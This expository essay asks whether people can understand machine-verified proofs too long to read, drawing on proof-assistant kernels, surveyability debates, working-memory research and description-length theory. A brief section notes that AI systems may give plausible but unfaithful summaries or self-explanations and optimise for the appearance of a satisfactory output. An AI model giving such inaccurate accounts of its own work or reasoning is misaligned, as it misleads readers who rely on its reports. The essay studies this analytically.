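# Can people understand a formal system too large to read, and can the system be trusted to summarise itself?

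## What would it mean to understand a formal system too large to read?

A formal system is a body of statements or instructions in an exact language, with fixed rules for what follows from what. Computer programs are formal systems, and so are mathematical proofs once someone writes them as code for a machine to check. Until recently, people wrote most of these texts, and other people could read them. Now computers also write them, and some are too long for anyone to read. An Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's AI, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose members work with proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At ten seconds a line, reading just one million lines would take almost four months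 without sleep.

A machine can confirm that every line of a formal text too large to read obeys the rules. It is less clear whether a person can understand the whole text, perhaps through a summary, and whether the AI system that produced the text can summarise it reliably. Both answers depend on what "understand" means and on what the machine check has already established.

### What the machine checks

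Logic textbooks define a formal proof exactly, as a finite list of assertions that ends in the one to prove (Devlin, 2014, *What is a proof, really?*). Each assertion is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. After a lifetime of reading, writing and refereeing proofs, Devlin had doubts about that definition. Mathematicians write prose, skip steps and count on the reader to fill them in.

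A proof assistant is software in which nobody can skip a step. Lean is one, and this is a complete Lean theorem in three lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The top line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The middle line assumes "p and q", calls that assumption h, and gives the conclusion, "q and p", after the colon. These two lines are the statement, the formal sentence that the proof establishes. The bottom line is the proof, which takes the right half of h, then the left half, and pairs them. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks the proof by checking that the pair has the type "q and p". If the halves were in the opposite order, the pair would have the type "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

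A small program called the kernel does this checking, after the rest of the software has helped a person or an AI build the proof object. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same division and calls it the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the trusted code to stay small however complicated the rest becomes. A bug in the search for a proof then doesn't compromise the result, because the kernel still checks the finished proof. According to *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel is small enough for outside developers to write their own version and check the same proof again.

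According to Lean's language reference, when the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The statement may still not mean what its author intended. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians take "natural numbers" here to start at 1. An AI that let them start at 0 could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Similarly, a program's specification, the formal description of what the program must do, may not match what its author intended.

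### Four things that understanding can mean

Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, use a toy proof to illustrate what a kernel does not do. The proof shows that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some integer k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is also even.

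A reader can know that each step of this proof is valid. Checking the steps takes only some algebra, and a kernel is better at it than a person.

Checking the two cases shows that the expression is always even, but not why. Factoring it as n(n + 3) gives the reason. Since n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, one of them is even, and so is their product. Avigad (2026) gives a richer example in *Mathematical Understanding*: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Every line is correct, but for Avigad the result stays mysterious. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image, a − bi, gives a² + b², which mathematicians call its norm.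 The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows directly.

A reader may also be able to rebuild the argument, which is how Hamami and Morris define understanding a proof. On their account, a proof has a plan shaped like a tree. The root is the goal of proving the theorem, each goal branches into smaller goals, and the tips are single inferences. The reader has to recover the tree and work out independently why each goal branches as it does. The toy proof first branches into even and odd cases, and a reader who sees why anyone would split it there can rebuild the proof without the page. To a reader who doesn't see why, the steps look "engendered by caprice", a phrase Hamami and Morris quote from Henri Poincaré.

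Finally, a reader may be able to predict the effect of changing a part. If the 3 in n² + 3n is changed to a 5, the result still holds, but if it is changed to a 2, the result fails at n = 1. Someone who has only checked the two cases must redo the algebra to learn this, while someone who knows the factorisation sees at once that any odd number works. The philosopher Stephen Grimm puts this ability near the centre of understanding. Hamami and Morris do not require it, but they expect that an expert who understands a proof will usually have it.

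A summary cannot show that a proof is valid, because it leaves out steps and any of them could be wrong. This matters little for a machine-checked proof, since the kernel has already checked every step. A summary is most useful for explaining why the theorem is true. Hamami and Morris cite the logician John Alan Robinson, who thought that a reader has to ignore the low-level detail to see the architecture of a proof at all.

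Rebuilding a proof from its summary depends on the reader as much as on the summary. The topologist William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), described how specialists in one subfield can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, though the same proof fills an hour's lecture and then 15 or 20 printed pages. The short version is enough because both specialists already know the rest. Readers of a machine's proof that uses unfamiliar methods may lack that background. A summary helps with prediction only if it records where the argument needs each assumption. This, at least, is easy to test by dropping an assumption, running the kernel again and seeing which steps fail.

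The plan-based account assumes that there is a plan to recover. Hamami and Morris consider proofs by language models, which may involve no planning, and suggest that readers can proceed as if a rational planner had written them. Their example is a short proof by induction in a form any mathematics student would recognise. It is little evidence that the approach would work for a million lines, where a reader might recover the tree and still find no good reason for the way it branches.

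### Must a proof be surveyable?

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before AI wrote any. Ludwig Wittgenstein wanted a proof to be surveyable. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) explains that he meant people could recognise the proof and reproduce it, even if it was long or difficult.

The proof of the four-colour theorem turned this into a practical dispute. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest such map. They assembled more than a thousand local arrangements of regions, at least one of which that map would have to contain, and used a computer to show that it could contain none of them. Appel and Haken later wrote of the dismay of mathematicians who had not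 followed the developments behind the proof.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what "proof" means. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditional proofs are convincing, a logician could formalise them, and people can survey them. Nobody could survey this proof, because checking the computer's part would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians accept that part because experience with computers has led them to trust the machine. They therefore know the theorem somewhat as they know the result of an experiment, and they could be wrong about it in similar ways.

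Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They prefer Bassler's distinction, in which a proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps suffice. Tymoczko conceded that a complete printout of the computer's work would be of little use to human mathematicians, which implies that checking each step would not have shown them why the steps suffice.

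Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. When one mathematician cannot follow another's long argument, nobody concludes that the argument is a proof in some new sense. Detlefsen and Luker argued the same year that nothing new had happened, because calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Appel remembered an early talk at Berkeley where people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that took 700 pages of hand calculation.

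The younger listeners had a point, since mathematicians do publish flawed proofs. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses several that others later repaired. Referees often cannot check a hundred-page paper line by line, and Klowden and Tao describe how experts rely on its "smell", the impression that the argument has a clear strategy and gives some insight. Thurston also thought the reliability of mathematics came mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from formal checking.

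If people trust a long human proof because they follow its ideas, however, they cannot trust a machine's proof for the same reason when nobody follows its ideas. They need other grounds, which a proof assistant's kernel provides. A proof assistant has since checked the four-colour theorem in full. This largely resolves Tymoczko's worry about error but leaves the gap between local and global survey unchanged.

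Thurston thought that this gap had been the real issue from the start. In his view, the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and he thought mathematicians' job was to advance that understanding. He compared the case to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and discover that they did not want the list. His account oversimplifies the history, since the mathematicians over forty at Berkeley did doubt the result, but it fairly well describes the situation after a kernel has removed that doubt.

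As Enayat recalls, Yehuda Rav reached a similar view by imagining a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs served only to settle truth, mathematicians who had it could stop proving things. Rav thought they would lose a great deal by stopping, because proofs contain methods and connections that mathematicians use elsewhere. This is also why they look for new proofs of theorems they already know.

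Thurston's essay has become the standard text for this position. He wrote it in answer to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that he never fully published the proof in question. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says* (2020), compare his account with those of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with digital tools and describe a very different practice. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that a more intelligible proof of the four-colour theorem needs more use of the computer. The goal would be a single run of one program, together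 with a proof that the program answers yes only if the theorem is true, so that people would have to understand a program instead of a mass of cases.

### From a correct proof to standard theory

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the work on a problem into five stages. He starts with the naive goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds stages to fix its shortcomings. That goal covers only the generation of proofs and rewards wrong ones, so mathematicians also need verification. Nobody may be able to explain a verified proof, so they need exposition too. Even a clear exposition does nothing for the field until other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own research, which Tao calls digestion. The last stage is canonicalization, in which the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with the right proof in place of the first one.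 Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

Verification establishes that a proof is valid, and exposition tries to explain why its result holds. Digestion requires more, because people who adapt an argument to a new problem must be able to rebuild it and predict what the change will break. Tao also uses "digestion" more broadly, for all the work of turning a correct proof into one that people understand, explain and reuse.

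AI has sped up generation and verification, and Tao expects a backlog of proofs waiting for the later stages. A public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated submissions, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. AI tools also write expositions, with what Tao calls a mixed record. Tao would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if it had been formally verified. This is a judgement about what mathematics is for, and an engineer who only needs the theorem to be true has no reason to share it.

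### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does or contains, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose someone asks how the toy proof about n² + 3n works and is told that it factors the expression into n(n + 3), one of whose factors must be even. The mathematics is right, and the answer is more illuminating than the proof, but it misdescribes the proof, which splits into cases and never factors the expression that way. A reader who believed the answer would look for a step that is not there. A complete list of the kernel's steps would be perfectly faithful but would help no one. The difference matters for AI in particular because Tao describes generative AI as optimising for the appearance of a satisfactory output, which is close to a definition of plausibility.

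How easily people can check whether an explanation is faithful depends on what they asked for. Anyone can check a summary of a proof or a program against the text itself. If the summary mentions a lemma (an intermediate result that is proved once, named and reused), a reader can find it, see which later steps rely on it, delete it and run the kernel again. The AI that wrote the text has no special authority here, since another model or a patient graduate student could write a rival summary from the same text.

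When a model is asked to report its own computation, it gives a self-explanation, which is its account in words of how it reached an output. Readers cannot simply check this account against an original text, because the rules that a neural network applies are spread across its numerical parameters. Avigad calls these rules impossible to describe explicitly. Tao points out that the inner workings of commercial models are also a corporate secret.

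One conversation can easily include both requests. The answer to "What does this lemma do in the proof?" is in the code, but "What made you try this lemma?" is about a computation that left no trace in the code, and a fluent reply may only be a good guess at how a mathematician would have thought of it.

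## How much of a formal argument can one person hold in mind?

To rebuild a proof from its plan, a reader has to keep in mind the current goal, the smaller goals it splits into, the assumptions in force and the result of the last step, all at the same time. Psychologists call the small store that holds such items while they are in use working memory, or short-term memory in older papers. Its size limits how many parts of an argument a person can compare at once, though not how much mathematics they can learn in a lifetime. It therefore also limits how much a summary can usefully present at once.

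### Seven items or four?

The best-known figure for this capacity is seven items, from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Memory span depends mostly on the number of items and very little on how much information each one contains. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options), so someone who can repeat seven digits is holding about 23 bits. A random word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, the same person could repeat only two or three words. Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud, one item per second. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits in total, and about five words, which carry about 50.

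Miller called such an item a chunk, a group of things that a person has learned to treat as one. Someone learning Morse code hears each dot and dash separately at first, then letters, then words and phrases. The string 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, too many for most people to repeat after one hearing. If a listener splits it into threes and renames each triple as a digit from 0 to 7, it becomes 504716, which is easy to repeat.

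The renaming takes practice. Miller describes how Sidney Smith taught codes like this one to 20 people for five or ten minutes. They all remembered longer strings afterwards, but the gain was smaller than calculated. Unless the renaming is almost automatic, the listener loses the next group while still working out the last one. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and reached about 40 binary digits.

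Miller suspected that the number seven was a coincidence, and Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that it was also too high. In ordinary memory tests people rehearse silently and group items as they go, so they recall more items than the number of chunks they hold in mind. Anyone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs", for example, has four things to remember instead of twelve. Cowan therefore collected experiments that make grouping difficult, such as by having people repeat a single word aloud while they study the list. People in these experiments recalled about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. The range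 of three to five is still in use, according to the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, which reports from a meeting in November 2024.

Not everyone accepts that working memory holds a fixed number of items. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memories fade with time however many there are, and that words and pictures have separate limits. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a long dispute between theories of about four fixed slots and theories of a shared resource, which people can spread over any number of items but with less precision as the number grows. The difference matters little in practice to a reader of proofs, because both kinds of theory imply that each extra item makes errors more likely.

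In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at random. They made more mistakes as the lists grew, but mostly by giving other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which belonged where. The equivalent mistake in a proof would be to remember that three quantities have upper bounds but attach the wrong bound to one of them.

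Four may also be too high for someone following an argument. Cowan's estimate excludes tasks in which people must store items and work on them at the same time, and following a proof is closer to those tasks than to repeating a list. One such task is comparing each item in a stream with the item three places earlier, which people find difficult even though three is within the limit.

### What chess masters remember

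Chess experts can seem to escape the limit, but only when the pieces are arranged as in a real game. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) asked a master, a strong club player and a beginner to look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory on another board. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

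The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess. Chase and Simon timed the players as they placed the pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. In middle games the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

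On their account, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the player uses the label to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory, so the limit applies to the number of items held at once, not to total knowledge. The name of a lemma can work the same way. "Gordan's lemma" is a single item for a mathematician who knows what it states and can recall how to use it. Other readers can't retrieve anything from the name, so a summary that mentions it saves them no effort.

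Chase and Simon expected from their theory that all three players would recall about the same number of chunks, but in middle games the master averaged 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master might have organised chunks into larger structures, or filled in some pieces from knowledge of how games usually look. In a later repetition, masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master had. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that experts keep some of their advantage even on random boards, so that result has needed correction too. The experiment also had only three players, although its main result agrees with earlier experiments by Adriaan de Groot.

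Chunks take years of practice to acquire, and a chess master is usually estimated to have stored about 50,000 of them. Mathematicians train in a comparable way, and the chunks they learn fit the mathematics they trained on. Specialists can use those chunks to follow a machine's proof that combines well-known lemmas in a new way. But if the proof introduces thousands of its own definitions, they are closer to a chess master looking at randomly placed pieces, at least until they have learned the definitions.

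### A proof that its author struggled to keep in his head

In July 2019 Peter Scholze spent a week on a difficult theorem in condensed mathematics, a new foundation for topology that he was developing with Dustin Clausen. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that he worked almost entirely in his head. By Thursday afternoon only one piece was missing. He was hungover on Friday but finished the proof that day, because he had no time at the weekend and doubted that he had "the mental capacity to rebuild this in my head again" on Monday.

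Even then Scholze was not certain that the proof was right. He described it as convoluted, with many moving parts, and said it was hard to know how much changing one parameter would move the others. He had every advantage that chunking can give, since he knew the field as well as anyone and had invented the argument himself, but he still found it hard to keep track of how the parts depended on one another. This fits Oberauer's view that working memory loses the links between items first, though one mathematician's recollection is hardly a test of it.

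Scholze wrote the proof down that November and a year later asked for help to check it in Lean. Johan Commelin divided the work into lemmas, and about a dozen mathematicians had contributed by May 2021, when they finished the part that worried Scholze most. They completed the whole theorem on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). Slides from the Topos Institute (2022) say that contributors could choose subprojects that suited them and did not need to understand the overall argument. The proof checker made sure that the parts fitted together. Slides from Lean (2026) describe the team as having verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

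A group can evidently establish that a proof is valid even when no member has all of it in mind. It is harder to see how a group could divide up the task that troubled Scholze. If twelve people each understand one lemma, they won't necessarily know how changing a parameter in one affects the other eleven. Somebody has to consider the lemmas together, and that person's working memory is as limited as anyone else's.

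### How programmers read code

Programmers read large formal texts every day, and researchers have used eye trackers and brain scanners to study how. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reviews this research and reports that experts tend to guess what a piece of code does and then look for details that would confirm the guess, whereas novices build up an interpretation step by step. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes an experiment in which twenty programmers read C programs with repetitive constructions. They skimmed the parts that followed a recurring pattern and moved around the text instead of reading it from top to bottom. The skimming is what one would expect if a familiar pattern takes up one place in memory however many lines it fills.

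Some of the brain imaging fits this pattern. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) describes the first study of this kind, in which Siegmund and colleagues scanned 17 computer science students while they read code that they had to work out from the bottom up. Five brain areas became active, including areas associated with dividing attention and with reading words silently. In a later experiment, described in *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), activity in the relevant areas was lower when the code contained "beacons", familiar cues that suggest what a passage is for. Lower activity is consistent with less effort, but a scan cannot show whether the reader's interpretation was correct.

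Reading code also seems to differ from reading prose. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) compares the brain's language system with its Multiple Demand system, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, while people read programs in Python and Scratch. Understanding the code did not depend mainly on the language system. Besides being shorter, a summary in ordinary English may therefore help by letting people read some of what they would otherwise have to work out, though they then have to rely on whoever worked it out.

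Good names also help. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019) found that programmers take longer to understand code with shorter identifiers, the names of variables and functions. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) compares code that keeps a calculation in place with code that moves it into a separate, named method. Some of the novices struggled to remember values as they read, and some said that a method's name helped them infer what it did. An accurate name gives the reader a ready-made label for a chunk, but a reader who trusts a misleading name will misunderstand the code.

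Machine-written text may have no helpful names. Analysts who reverse-engineer software often face this problem because they start from machine code without the programmer's comments. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* describes two techniques that Smits used to reduce their mental load, both of which a good summary would also use: filtering out irrelevant output from their tools and arranging the rest in a familiar form.

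Much less is known about the effect of size. *GazePrinter* notes that most experiments in its review used a single file. In the exception, 34 experienced programmers had 90 minutes to work on an industrial-scale program, which may have overwhelmed some of them. Even on a small scale, better presentation does not always improve understanding. In an experiment with 62 participants, highlighting the blocks of a program changed where novices looked but not how well they understood it. These experiments cannot show how a person would cope with millions of lines, so any estimate has to come from arithmetic.

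### A tree of summaries

In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long. Computer checks by Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, the long version would take one person about 47,000 hours to read, or almost 24 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The short one would take 211 hours, a little over five weeks.

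Suppose nobody reads the lines in order, and an AI or a team of people summarises them instead. Each summary at the bottom level covers four lines, each one at the next level covers four of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the whole proof. Each extra level lets the tree cover four times as many lines. Eight levels cover 65,536 lines and twelve cover 16.8 million, so the two versions need about eight and twelve levels respectively.

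| Version | Reading time at 10 seconds a line | Levels, at four items per summary | Chance that every summary on one path is right, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million lines | about 47,000 hours | about 12 | about 89% |
| 76,000 lines | about 211 hours | about 8 | about 92% |

Doubling the length of a proof adds only half a level to the tree, and a reader who starts at the top can reach any line in the long version by reading twelve short summaries. The exact limit on working memory changes the depth only moderately. With five items per summary, the long version needs about ten levels, and with three it needs about fifteen.

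Accuracy is more of a problem. If each summary independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve on a path are right is 0.99¹², or about 89%. To raise that to 99%, each summary would have to be right about 99.92% of the time. A reader who follows one path also sees very little of the tree, which contains about 5.7 million summaries for the long version. At a 1% error rate, about 57,000 of them would be wrong.

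These figures rest on assumptions that would hold less well for a real proof. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that misreads a definition may misread it everywhere, which concentrates the mistakes on certain paths. Errors can also spread upwards, since whoever writes a summary works from the four below it. The 99% would then hold only for summaries whose sources were correct. Many low-level mistakes would disappear as the summaries left out detail, but a mistake about which assumption a lemma needs could reach the top.

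The calculation also assumes that the reader already knows every item. That may be true near the bottom, where an item might be a line of algebra. Higher up, each item stands for thousands or millions of lines, and a reader who has never met the idea must learn it before it can serve as one chunk. A reader might finish twelve summaries in an hour but need months to absorb them. On the other hand, the calculation groups lines in fours regardless of content, while a sensible summary could cover a thousand routine lines in a sentence, as the programmers who skimmed repetitive code did. This would make parts of the tree much shallower.

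The most serious difficulty is that a tree puts each part of the proof in one place, while the proof may use that part in many places. If a summary has four items and two of them rely on bounds from a distant branch, the reader has six things to hold in mind and must leave the path to find out what the bounds are. If changing one bound forces changes in all the main branches, no single path shows how the proof works, even if its summaries are accurate. Scholze's moving parts depended on each other in this way. The tree is a good guide only where a system divides into nearly separate parts, and improving the reader's memory would not make a system divide that way.

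### Thinking that one understands

Someone who has read the top three levels of such a tree has read 21 summaries and may well feel they understand the proof. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how reliable this feeling is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

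People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their other kinds of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) summarises a comparison in which the illusion was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures. One explanation is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Readers of a proof summary can easily make the same mistake, because it is easier to report what a lemma establishes than how it is proved. Education may not help. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday ones.

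Later experiments found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the other five devices as well. Two further experiments found the same effect when comparing people who explained something with people who only copied out a text. People who had tried to explain a zipper, for example, reported knowing less about how snow forms. A failed explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so a lower rating does not show which part they failed to understand.

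Weak evidence suggests that people judge their own understanding less accurately when they are also holding other things in memory. Gaviria and Corredor gave students extra memory tasks while they rated their understanding of historical events. The tasks had no direct effect on how much students overestimated their understanding, but in an exploratory analysis of 255 students, those who did worse on the tasks overestimated it more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy answers from AI will increase such overestimation, because people confuse what they can look up with what they know.

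None of these experiments used machine-checked proofs, but the same method would be easy to apply to such proofs. A person could read a summary of a proof, put it away, and write down why the proof splits into its main branches and what each branch uses from the others. Missing links would show up in the written explanation, even if the person had not noticed a gap in their understanding.

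## Does a short summary always exist?

A tree of summaries works only if someone can always condense a few items into one and keep what the reader needs. Mathematicians have an exact theory of how short a description can be. It shows that most long texts have no short description, but that every provable theorem has a proof that does. We can't infer much from either result about what a person can understand, because that also depends on how long it takes to recover the full text from the description and which details the reader can do without.

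### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Andrey Kolmogorov first published on the idea in 1963. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The first million digits of pi look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

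Most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. Programs are also strings of binary digits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ of them have n − 20 digits or fewer. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 500,000 of the n-digit strings has a program that short, whether n is a thousand or a billion.

A proof is not a typical string, however, because it has to follow the rules of its formal system. Every provable statement has a proof with a very short description. For a theorem T, a program can generate all possible texts in order of length, check each one with the kernel and stop at the first proof of T. The program contains only the kernel, the statement of T and a few lines of instructions, but its output could be a billion lines long. The program is a complete description of that proof, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand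 why T is true.

### Descriptions that take too long to unfold

Such a program is also too slow to be practical. A proof of only 125 characters is 1,000 binary digits long, so the program might have to try about 10³⁰¹ texts before reaching it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett recommends a measure that accounts for running time, called logical depth. The logical depth of a text is roughly the time that short programs need to produce it.

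The exact definition uses a computer that runs a random program, with each binary digit chosen by a coin toss. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer outputs the text x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. The text is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if Pₜ(x) is less than 2⁻ᵇ times P(x). A program of length L is chosen with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so a program that outputs a deep text x within t steps must be more than b digits longer than −log₂ P(x), which is close to the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A quick description of a deep text therefore has to be longer than the shortest one.

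A string of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because a program that quotes it runs quickly and is about as short as any program that prints it. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the obvious short program takes a long time to run, but Bennett notes that this is unproven.

A useful summary has to be short and quick to expand. For a human reader, a short description that takes a billion steps of calculation to expand is no better than a text of a billion lines.

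### What lemmas save

Names for intermediate results can achieve both. To calculate x¹⁰²⁴, one can square x and call the result a, square a to get b, and so on. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so ten are enough. Without names, the calculation is written as 1,024 copies of x with 1,023 multiplications between them. Lemmas shorten proofs in the same way. If each lemma in a chain uses the one before it twice, ten lemmas replace 1,024 copies of the argument the chain starts from.

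Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this saving in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. They took about 460,000 entries (definitions, lemmas and theorems) and repeatedly replaced names with their definitions until only primitive symbols remained. As written, a typical entry has 50 to 120 tokens (words or symbols), however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. Its expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the deepest entries have about 300 layers. One theorem in algebraic geometry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. That is too long to read, but a reader can instead unfold one layer at a time and stop at the first familiar name.

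Names save this much only when the material has the right structure. One can write any number below a million as a sum of at most 54 terms, using 1 and the names 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. This works because only the total matters, not the order of the terms. Aksenov and colleagues prove that for strings of letters, where order does matter, even a fairly large stock of names shortens the worst cases by no more than a constant factor. Mathlib behaves more like the numbers than the strings, and Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is a small, compressible part of all formal mathematics.

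*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people would have to keep to the compressible part of mathematics, since they could not handle a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ steps either. This gives some reason to expect an AI's proofs to have structure. But a computer can handle a billion-line proof with little structure, which is far too long for a person to read. Mathlib is also a biased sample, because it contains the mathematics that people have managed to organise.

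### Proofs without lemmas and proofs with stronger axioms

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always remove the lemmas from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic whose statements can be about all objects of some kind but not about all their properties. The proof may become much longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov constructed sequences of theorems whose proofs grow slowly with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of powers of two: 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. This growth is much faster than in the squaring example because a proof can apply a general lemma to a different number each time, including numbers that earlier uses of the lemma produced.

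An enormous proof is therefore weak evidence that a theorem needs an enormous explanation. It may be long only because the program that found it did not look for lemmas. But a shorter proof may require the reader to learn new ideas. A proof without lemmas contains only formulas built from parts of the theorem, while a good lemma may introduce an idea that does not appear in the theorem.

Stronger axioms can shorten proofs too. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that the saving can exceed any computable bound. An example uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The statement to prove is "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a proof that short existed, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove this by checking the short proof. The axioms would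 then prove both the statement and its opposite. So if they are consistent, no proof that short exists and the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every text with fewer than a googolplex symbols, but any proof it has must be at least a googolplex symbols long. The argument here takes only a few lines because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. A short summary may likewise rest on an assumption that the original did not need, and a reader who relies on the summary has to accept that assumption.

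George Boolos devised an example in which the short proof is easier to follow, and Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave it to automatic theorem provers in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* The example uses a function f that grows extremely fast. The value of f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos. The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos. If 1 has some property D, and the number after any number with D also has D, then f(5, 5) must have D. A first-order proof without lemmas has to go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time, which would make it too long to fit in the universe.

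The short proof uses second-order logic, in which statements can be about properties. A property is inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. If f(x, y) has every inductive property for all y, then so does f(x + 1, y). Applying this lemma four times takes x from 1 to 5, and D is inductive, so f(5, y) has D for all y.

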